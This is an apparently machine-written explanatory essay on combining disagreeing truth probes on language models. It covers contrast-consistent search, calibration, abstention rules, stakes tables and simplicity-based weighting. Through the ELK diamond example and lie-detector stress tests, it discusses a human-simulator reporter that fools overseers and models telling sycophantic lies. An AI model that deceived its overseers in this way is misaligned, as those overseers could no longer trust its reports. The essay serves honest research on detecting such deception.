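# Averages, worst cases and ranges as answers when truth probes disagree

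## Several probes for truth, and what to do when they disagree

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, without changing the model, and scores some property of the text. A truth probe scores whether a statement is true. Most truth probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a fixed coefficient, add up the results and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. This amounts to measuring how far the activations lie along one direction in a space with many dimensions.

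People want truth probes because a model may contain information that human labellers cannot check. Developers commonly train models on human judgements of which answers are good, so training rewards wrong answers that the judges mistake for good ones. Models already far outperform people on some tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), for example, describes pretrained models as strongly superhuman at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. That question matters little, but it would matter more whether a piece of code hides a flaw that no reviewer can spot. If the model's activations contain the answer, a probe might find it without relying on what the model writes or what the reviewer believes.

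More than one probe can pass every available check. Suppose someone must decide whether to install a software update, and four probes give the statement "this software update is safe" probabilities of 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.30. All four match every label that people can supply with confidence, so each reads a candidate, meaning a truth-like feature that is still compatible with the evidence. Suppose also that the evidence favours some candidates over others, so that their probabilities of being the right one are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

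### Contrast-consistent search and the short list

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for building a truth probe without labels. The method is no longer current, but the argument that grew out of it still defines the problem.

The method takes a yes-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word ended the text. The probe then maps the two versions to probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average:

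$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the other term favors confident answers. It is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Across ten datasets, the resulting probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for probes that learned from labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. A test with misleading prompts may be more informative. Placing wrong answers before the question barely affected most models, but it cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

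The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues took whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which adds one bit of outside information. Collin Burns, the first author, later argued that few further bits should be needed. On this view, a model consistently computes a feature only if the feature helps it predict text. Whether a statement is true would help, as would whether a person would believe it, but whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it mostly would not. There should therefore be few truth-like features, and a researcher could list them by repeating the search, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. If the list includes what the model itself takes to be true, the researcher then only has to choose among the entries. Burns guessed that this choice would take one to three bits, meaning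 two to eight candidates (the four for the software update make two bits), and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference to the argument.

Fabien Roger disputed the count in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger ran the search twenty times on the same activations, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the original direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of such directions often work too, so Roger put the missing information at 20 bits or more, which is over a million candidates. Burns replied that what matters is how many directions sort statements differently. Twenty directions that produce the same split into true and false are, for practical purposes, one candidate. That seems right for someone who has to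 act on the verdicts, but it leaves open how often the twenty would disagree on questions outside the test sets.

A feature can also be on the list without having anything to do with knowledge, since arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency test. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) saw this in practice on a set of political statements. Even when they prompted for factual correctness, nearly every method they tried, including contrast-consistent search, produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness.

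### The stolen diamond

The most worrying pair of candidates comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted pictures look good. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and doctor the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. If the system predicts that picture correctly, its computation must take the tampering into account.

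Suppose we train a reporter, an add-on that reads this computation, to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training, because they give identical answers in these cases. The direct reading (Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator) converts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the direct reading answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and therefore fits the training data better.

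Burns proposed telling the two apart by using questions too hard for people. On these, a feature that tracks human opinion should be near 50/50, while one that tracks what the model takes to be true should be confident. This works when people know they don't know the answer. The vault case is different because a person looking at a clear picture of a diamond would be confident and wrong, and so would the human simulator.

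Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the worry precise, with an example close to the software update. An agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of them right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label are then equally good policies, until code arrives with a flaw too subtle for the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some outside it, a training strategy with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the simulator. The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on behaviour. Probes read activations and might do better, but anyone who chooses between two probes by checking them against the engineer's labels faces the same ambiguity again. (Whether the human simulator is at least the more complicated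 of the two, and less likely for that reason, is a separate argument.)

We can't tell from the four scores alone why the probes disagree. The three high scores for the update could all come from features that track what a reviewer would believe, while the 0.30 is the direct reading. Or the 0.30 could come from a probe that reacts to unusual formatting.

### Eight probes on the same models

Truth probes built from different data do disagree in practice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each of 1,486 yes-no questions twice, falsely in persona and truthfully as the ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses. They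 scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false answer scores higher than every true one.

When each answer appears under the prompt that produced it, a probe can do well just by detecting the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers under the same persona prompt. In another of their tests, truth and obedience conflict because the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. Some of the AUROCs for Llama were as follows.

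| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and Spanish words, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Scientific facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
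| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Simple facts, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second column shows that four of the five older probes are not interchangeable, though they might seem so from the first. Results also depend on the model. The probe in the top row was steady on Llama but fell to 0.215 on Gemma 4 under the shared persona prompt.

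The new probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both persona tests, so on this evidence it is the one to prefer. But von Klinski and colleagues expect further confounders, and a probe that does well on every known test can still fail the next one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of their confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

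Other recent results fit this pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance on lies that a model tells to please its user. A probe trained on all the data at once did well everywhere. They conclude that broad and narrow truth directions coexist in a model. This fits the idea of several candidates better than that of a very short list. Results also vary by network layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but got negated statements backwards in layers 4 to 10. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*,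 caution that their own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

### Declining to answer, and the alternatives

When probes disagree in this way, a system can abstain and pass the question to a human or to further checks. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, showed that abstaining can guarantee zero error. Their rule considers all the classifiers in some set that get every training label right, and answers only when they all agree. If the correct classifier is among them, any answer they all give must be correct. No other rule with that guarantee answers more questions.

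The unanimity rule reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. For a finite set of classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the share of refusals shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels. For linear classifiers, which include most probes, they construct a case where guaranteeing zero error forces the system to refuse every question. The finite-set result also assumes that labelled and future questions come from the same source, so labels on easy questions don't ensure that it holds for questions about a doctored camera. With a cut-off at 0.5, the four candidates split three to one on the software update, so the unanimity rule abstains.

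Whether that is a good bargain depends on the stakes. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their error rate at equal coverage, which stops a system from looking accurate simply because it answers very little. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts both into one score. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one costs $\tau$ and a refusal counts as nothing, so the average per question is

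$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

where risk is the error rate among the answers given. With $\tau = 0.9$, a system that answers all of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong scores −0.02. One that answers 60 and gets 3 wrong scores 0.03. A system that always abstains scores exactly zero, and that is generous, since a human reviewer's time costs something and an update left uninstalled may have contained an urgent repair.

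Three procedures produce an answer instead of a refusal. Averaging combines the candidates' probabilities, using their weights, into a single number. For the update, the ordinary weighted mean is 0.88. A worst-case rule judges each action by the plausible candidate under which it does worst, so it would use 0.30 to judge installing the update if the fourth candidate counts as plausible. A range report gives the lowest and highest probabilities, which are 0.30 and 0.97.

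### Unsure of the statement, or unsure which candidate to believe

If all four candidates gave another update 0.88, the weighted mean would be the same as before. The candidates would agree on a 12% chance that the update is unsafe, so finding out which of them is right would not change the probability. With the original update, finding that out could move the probability to 0.97 or to 0.30.

The machine-learning literature calls uncertainty about the statement aleatoric and uncertainty about which candidate to believe epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with two extremes. In one, every classifier in a group gives every answer about the same probability. In the other, each classifier gives a single answer with certainty, but the group is split equally between the answers. With two possible answers, both groups average to 50/50.

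A standard formula separates the two amounts. Entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, measures the uncertainty in a probability, from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50/50. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, the entropy of the averaged probability equals the average entropy of the individual ones plus a remainder that comes from disagreement. With weights $w_i$ and probabilities $p_i$:

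$$H\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i H(p_i) + I$$

The total is about 0.53 bits for both the original update and the update with four scores of 0.88. For the original, 0.36 bits come from the candidates' own uncertainty and 0.17 from disagreement between them. For the other, the disagreement is zero, so the whole total comes from the candidates' own uncertainty.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the disagreement part as reducible in principle, because more data shifts the weights. For truth probes, it has to be data on which the candidates differ. More labels on questions that people can already check may leave the weights on the human simulator and the direct reading unchanged. The other part is reliable only if the probes' own confidence is. When Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, which ought to get middling scores,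 the methods were about as confident on the value claims as on the mathematics. Entropy also ignores consequences. Installing an unsafe update may do a hundred times as much harm as delaying a safe one, but the 0.17 bits would be the same if the harms were reversed.

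## Putting the probes on one scale and writing down the stakes

Averages, worst-case rules and range reports all start from probabilities, but a raw probe score isn't a probability. A linear probe outputs a number with no fixed unit, so a score of 3 may mean near-certainty from one probe and little more than a guess from another. To get the four probabilities for the software update (0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.30), someone must already have put the probes on a common scale. Whoever combines them also needs to know whether the probes provide four separate pieces of evidence and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

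### From raw scores to probabilities

The first step is to settle the probe's sign, because contrast-consistent search doesn't determine which end of the scale means true, and a mistake would turn the fourth candidate's 0.30 into 0.70. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes the usual check, which is to test the probe on labelled questions and flip it if its accuracy is below 0.5. If a probe is right 80% of the time, a check on 25 independent labelled questions will give the wrong sign less than once in a thousand tries. Burns and colleagues also suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, replace the labels. Using "and" to join a statement from one end of the scale with a statement from the other should give a false statement, so the end where these conjunctions land is the false end.

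The answer can depend on which labels one uses. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe on Llama that had been trained on cities and Spanish words. It did well on the personas but got most answers backwards when truth conflicted with a formatting instruction. Using labels from the formatting cases would have reversed the probe's output.

Next comes calibration. A probe is calibrated if about 90% of the statements that it scores at 0.9 are true, and likewise for every other score. The standard tool is logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, which passes the raw score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

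$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

The slope $a$ and the offset $b$ are the values that make the known labels most probable on statements not used to train the probe. The sum $as + b$ is the log-odds of the statement, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = -1$, a raw score of 3 gives log-odds of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97. If a probe already outputs numbers between 0 and 1, $s$ can be the log-odds of that output, and a slope below 1 then corrects overconfidence. For example, a slope of 0.5 with no offset turns 0.99 into 0.91.

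A positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports positive slopes for all 22 model-task pairs, though these were for the confidence that models stated in their answers, not for probes. A negative slope for a truth probe would suggest that someone got the sign wrong.

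Stretching every probe's scores to the same spread requires no labels, but it doesn't make the scores equally informative. Canavan and colleagues tried this before combining probes, on mathematics problems where the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, and it made performance worse.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how far off raw scores can be. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a right and a wrong answer, and had another model rewrite the pairs in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained truth probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, was 0.341 across the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling cut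 this to 0.135, while a more flexible method cut it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted a small calibration set. Good calibration conventionally means an error below 0.05, which 15 of the 16 combinations did not achieve even after Platt scaling.

### Easy labels, hard questions

Calibration needs questions that people can answer, whereas the probes are there for questions that people can't. Several things can go wrong in between.

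The share of true statements may change. Suppose half of the labelled updates were safe, but only a fifth of the difficult ones are. Even if safe and unsafe updates each get the same spread of scores as before, the odds behind every score fall to a quarter of their earlier value, so a calibrated 0.90 should now be 0.69. Hard questions may also bring the scores of true and false statements closer together. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the right slope is proportional to the distance between the two curves. Halving that distance around the same midpoint halves the log-odds of every score, so 0.97 should become 0.85.

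A modest number of labels on hard questions would expose either problem, but they wouldn't expose a human simulator if they came from the people it simulates. Its calibrated 0.97 on a hard question may then only mean that a reviewer would almost certainly believe the update is safe. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that, for any calibrated probe, calibration alone doesn't establish that the probability is the model's own degree of belief. A human simulator might also pick up human overconfidence, which grows with difficulty according to research summarised in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), though that pattern may be only a statistical artefact of noisy confidence judgements.

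In experiments, probes' rankings of statements tend to hold up better than their probability scales when the questions change. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes on English problems to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, then applied them to nine other languages. For Qwen3-4B, the English-trained probes had an average AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each target language, but their calibration error was four times as large (0.125 against 0.031). The change was in language, but the problems also became harder for the model, whose success rate fell from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili.

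*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether a threshold for when a model answers or abstains, set on easy questions, also works on hard ones. With such a threshold, a Qwen model had an error rate of 23.3% on hard questions, well above the target.

Even the ranking can fail. The AUROC of the probes of Mishra and colleagues fell by 0.12 on one other set of medical questions and by 0.21 on another, where they did little better than chance. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements carried over to expert and trivia questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on comparisons between numbers, and it separated malicious from harmless sequences of computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter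 one.

Varying the labels seems to reduce calibration error more than correcting the scale afterwards. When Paganelli and colleagues spread the same number of training problems over all ten languages, the error fell to 0.043. Platt scaling of the English probes, with labels from all ten languages, only reduced it to 0.099. For software, old updates whose faults were found months after reviewers approved them would be a natural source of hard labels.

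### Counting one candidate twice

Two well-calibrated probes may still be the same candidate. With equal weights, the mean of the four probabilities for the update is 0.78. If somebody retrains the fourth probe, which gives 0.30, twice, gets practically the same direction each time and adds both copies to the list, the mean falls to 0.62, even though the copies add no information about the update. The lowest and highest probabilities remain 0.30 and 0.97, so the copies don't change a range report or a worst-case rule that counts all the candidates as plausible.

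Exact copies are easy to spot, but near-copies are harder, and different origins don't rule them out. Recent work on panels of language models gives an idea of how to measure the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, then inserted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into a formula from survey sampling:

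$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent judges. With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the judges came from different developers. More sophisticated weighting barely helped because the judges' errors overlapped.

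If the original four probes err independently, adding the two copies reduces the effective number of probes from four to three. The six probes form 15 pairs, of which three have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the average correlation is 0.2 and the same formula gives $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.2) = 3$. The effective number falls because a single candidate now gets half the weight in the mean.

There is no single correct count, though. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models amounted to about two votes based only on whether their answers were right or wrong, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 votes based on how varied their departures from human answers were.

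A bigger obstacle for truth probes is that the four candidates make no errors on the available labels, so there are none to correlate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a partial way to deal with this for whole models. They measured how much structure the unlabelled answers of 38 models shared by testing how well a compression program could shrink them together. Pairs that shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally able panels.

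A simpler check for probes on a single model is to run all of them on many hard, unlabelled questions and correlate their log-odds. Two probes that agree throughout should share one weight, even if they agree because both are right. How large that weight should be is a separate question. The candidate probes are rival hypotheses about which feature is the truth, and listing a hypothesis twice doesn't make it more probable.

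A high correlation between two probes isn't enough to justify merging them. The direct reading and the human simulator might agree on 999 questions out of 1,000 and differ only on the one about the doctored camera. Anyone merging probes should first look at the few cases where they disagree.

### The stakes table

Suppose deploying a safe update gains 1, deploying an unsafe one loses $L$, and not deploying gives 0. A third option is to abstain and send the update to a review, which subtracts 0.2 from the payoff and reveals whether the update is safe. The update is then deployed if it is safe and withheld otherwise.

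| Action | Update is safe | Update is unsafe | Expected value if the probability of safety is $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | $-L$ | $p - (1-p)L$ |
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review first | 0.8 | −0.2 | $p - 0.2$ |

The zeros and the 1 are only a choice of units. If keeping the old version is harmful, we can still get them by subtracting each column's value for not deploying from every entry in that column, then dividing every entry in the table by the gain from a safe update.

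Leaving the review aside, deploying is better than not deploying when $p - (1-p)L > 0$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1 + L) > L$, so the decision threshold is

$$p > \frac{L}{L+1}$$

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. It is 0.9 for $L = 9$ and 0.99 for $L = 99$. Equivalently, a candidate supports deploying as long as $L$ is below its odds, $p/(1-p)$. With the review available, the condition for deploying at once is $(1-p)L < 0.2$, meaning that the expected loss the review would prevent is smaller than its price. (This assumes that $p$ is above 0.2, as it is for all four candidates. Below that, a review is worth less than not deploying.)

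| Candidate's probability | Deploying beats not deploying if $L$ is below | Deploying beats a review if $L$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 32.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.94 | 15.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

In a choice between deploying and not deploying, the candidates' disagreement matters only if the threshold lies between 0.30 and 0.97, which corresponds to an $L$ between about 0.43 and 32. Outside that interval, all four candidates lead to the same action, and so does any average of them, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values. If an unsafe update does a hundred times as much harm as a safe one does good, the threshold is 0.990, and we can decide not to deploy without finding out which probe is right.

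Inside the interval, the earlier preparation can decide the outcome. The two copies of the fourth probe would reverse the decision based on the equal-weight mean for any $L$ between 1.6 and 3.5. Calibration matters most near the top of the scale, where going from 0.94 to 0.97 doubles the loss that a candidate can justify risking. The average error that Mishra and colleagues measured after Platt scaling was more than four times that difference, so the second decimal place of a probe's output deserves little trust when the stakes are high.

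The option of a review narrows the interval of $L$ over which the four candidates lead to different choices. Deploying at once is best under all four when $L$ is below 0.29, and a review is best under all four when it is above 6.7. Without that option, they would still lead to different choices about deploying between 6.7 and 32. The unanimity rule from El-Yaniv and Wiener, with its cut-off at 0.5, ignores the price, so it would call for a review even at $L = 0.2$, where deploying is the better choice under all four candidates.

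These results assume that the review is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewers approve every safe update but catch only 90% of the unsafe ones, and that $L$ is 10. Under the fourth candidate, the review is worth $0.3 - 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 10 - 0.2 = -0.6$, so not deploying is better. Under the other three, the review is still the best option, so the candidates disagree again. If the fourth candidate is the direct reading and the rest track what reviewers believe, reviewers may catch fewer than 90% of the unsafe updates, because the updates on which the candidates differ are the ones that fool reviewers.

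## Weighting the candidates by simplicity, fit and trusted labels

So far, the weights on the four candidates for the software update (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) have been assumptions. Any weighted average depends on them, and a worst-case rule may use them to leave out candidates that are too improbable. The standard way to calculate them combines a preference for simple candidates with a reward for predicting the evidence:

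$$w_i \propto 2^{-K_i} \times P(E \mid i)$$

$K_i$ is the description length of candidate $i$, the number of bits needed to write it down. $P(E \mid i)$ is the candidate's likelihood, the probability it gave the evidence $E$, such as a set of trusted labels. Dividing each product by the total makes the weights sum to 1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the same rule for weighing theories about the world. Every extra bit halves the weight, so if two candidates fit equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

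If the four candidates fit the labels equally well, their weights imply that the second is 0.4 bits longer than the first, the third 1 bit longer and the fourth 2 bits longer. These differences are tiny compared with the size of a linear probe. On a layer with 4,096 activations, a probe with one 8-bit coefficient per activation takes 32,768 bits to store.

### Counting the bits in a probe

Linear probes can't be ranked by simplicity using storage size, because all linear probes on a layer have the same number of coefficients. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a better measure. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the model's activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the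 probability the probe gives that label. A label takes 0.04 bits at a probability of 0.97, 1 bit at 0.5 and 4.3 bits at 0.05. The total over all labels measures fit, and 2 to the minus that total is the likelihood.

The receiver doesn't have the probe, however, so the sender must send it too. The total length of the message is the length of the probe plus the length of the labels given the probe, and a candidate's weight is proportional to 2^(−total length).

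Voita and Titov account for the probe's complexity in two ways. The variational code treats each coefficient as a range of values, so a coefficient that can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions needs few digits. The online code never sends the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks need few bits. The online total already includes how well the probe fits the labels, so multiplying it by the likelihood counts the fit twice.

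They tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random type, which a large probe can memorise. On the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random types (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Code length revealed the memorisation that accuracy missed, since the random types took 267,000 bits to send with the variational code and the real ones took 163,000. One layer up, the random types took 470,000 bits and the real ones 85,000.

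Labels on easy questions won't separate the truth candidates, since all the candidates reproduce them. One could instead use each candidate to label a wide range of questions, including hard ones, and measure how many bits it takes to send those labels to someone who has the activations. A short code would mean that the candidate follows a clear pattern in the activations.

Code-length estimates are too imprecise to use as weights. For the real word types one layer up, the variational code gave 85,000 bits and the online code 96,000, for about 950,000 labels. These agree well enough to tell real types from random ones, but not to set weights, because a difference of only 5 bits already means odds of 32 to 1. The discrepancy would be smaller with a few hundred truth labels, but it would have to shrink by a factor of thousands. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*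 (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often loose and online codes much tighter. That is a reason to use the online code, though it doesn't show that the code is accurate to within 5 bits.

A candidate's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a reason to favour simple hypotheses: a flexible one spreads its probability over many possible observations and so leaves less for the ones that occur. But it also points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Similarly, a probe direction that uses a single activation has a short description if the code lists activations one by one, and a long one if the code first rotates the axes. Both codes are valid, and switching between them could easily change which of two candidates ranks higher.

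### Is the direct reading the simpler candidate?

Even with a perfect measure of simplicity, it would be unclear which candidate it favours. Christiano and colleagues first argue that the direct reading is simpler. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people picture the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, whereas the direct reading only has to define each human concept in terms of the AI system's own variables. Penalising complexity during training should therefore favour the direct reading, especially in a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as where the diamond is.

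Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. The length of the direct reading depends on how far the system's picture of the world is from ours, while the length of the human simulator depends only on our picture. Suppose the system represents a room as rigid bodies, and we ask it how many people are there. The definition of a person is then fairly short. It gets longer if the system represents the room as molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. Eventually, the direct reading becomes more complicated than the simulator, even for this one question. They concede that the example isn't very realistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers. Still, they think that translating the inner workings of existing neural networks into human terms may already be complicated.

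A penalty on computing time seemed more promising to them. The simulator has to work through the human model for every question, while the direct reading can reuse conclusions the system has already reached. But if the training questions are easy enough for the human model, the simulator may still be faster.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original problem, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several kinds of proposal ran into the same difficulty, which was that a modified simulator could satisfy them. One was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening and not only on the video. A simulator can satisfy this by using the system's internal state to pick at random among the many situations that fit the video. Another was to penalise reporters that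 would help someone predict human behaviour, but a scrambled simulator passes that test. If the plain simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct reading, these modified versions are too.

Burns had argued that a researcher could find what a model takes to be true without labels. Paul Christiano replied that the main question was how simply the model represents truth, not whether the method uses labels. If truth is a single direction in the activations, reading it off is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. It is less clear why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in human language so simply. Christiano still thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler than working out which answer will score best, at least until some time after models pass human level.

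But the original argument for the direct reading is much weaker for a probe on a language model, because it assumes that the simulator has to build a model of human beliefs from scratch. A language model has learned from human text, so it may well already compute what a person would believe, and the probe would then only have to read the result. That may take no more bits than reading the model's own view, so a simplicity prior could favour either candidate by a few bits, for reasons unrelated to truth.

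### Five bits against two labels

Suppose only two candidates remain for another update, and both fit every label so far. The human simulator is 5 bits shorter and gives a probability of 0.97 that the update is safe, whereas the direct reading gives 0.05. Five bits make the odds $2^5 = 32$ to 1 in favour of the simulator, so its weight is 32/33, or 0.97. The weighted mean is

$$\tfrac{32}{33} \times 0.97 + \tfrac{1}{33} \times 0.05 \approx 0.94$$

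which is nearly the same as if the direct reading didn't exist. Now suppose we get trusted labels on other questions where the two disagree, and that each label is nine times as probable under the direct reading as under the simulator. Each one multiplies the odds by 9.

| Labels on disputed questions | Odds, simulator to direct reading | Weight of the direct reading | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
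| 0 | 32 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 32 to 9 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 32 to 81 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 32 to 729 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Two labels thus outweigh the simplicity prior. But a label to which both candidates give the same probability multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, so adding even a thousand such labels would leave the mean at 0.94.

Near-agreement is more misleading. Suppose that on 1,000 easy true statements, the simulator gives 0.97 every time and the direct reading gives 0.96. Each label favours the simulator by only about 1%, but together they add 15 bits in its favour, or odds of more than 30,000 to 1. This shows only that the simulator is slightly better calibrated on easy questions. Anyone using the formula should therefore recalibrate the candidates first, and check how much of the final weight comes from questions on which they give the same verdict.

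If one label in ten is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the probes' readings, 9 to 1 is also the most that a single label can favour a candidate, however confident the probes are. But if the labels come from reviewers, some errors will occur exactly where the simulator predicts them. One such label moves the odds in the wrong direction, from 32 to 1 up to 288 to 1, and raises the mean to 0.97.

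This is why the source of the labels matters so much. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns evaluators who would make mistakes outside training, but they also find that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. People whose beliefs are in dispute can't easily give correct feedback on the disputed questions, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as updates whose faults were discovered later.

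For the original four candidates, a single good label that favours the fourth by 9 to 1 over each of the other three would raise the fourth's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and lower the weighted mean from 0.88 to 0.62.

### Consistency as a substitute for labels

When trusted labels are scarce, one could measure fit another way, such as by the loss from contrast-consistent search. A low loss would be good evidence that a candidate is the right one if few features besides truth made the loss small.

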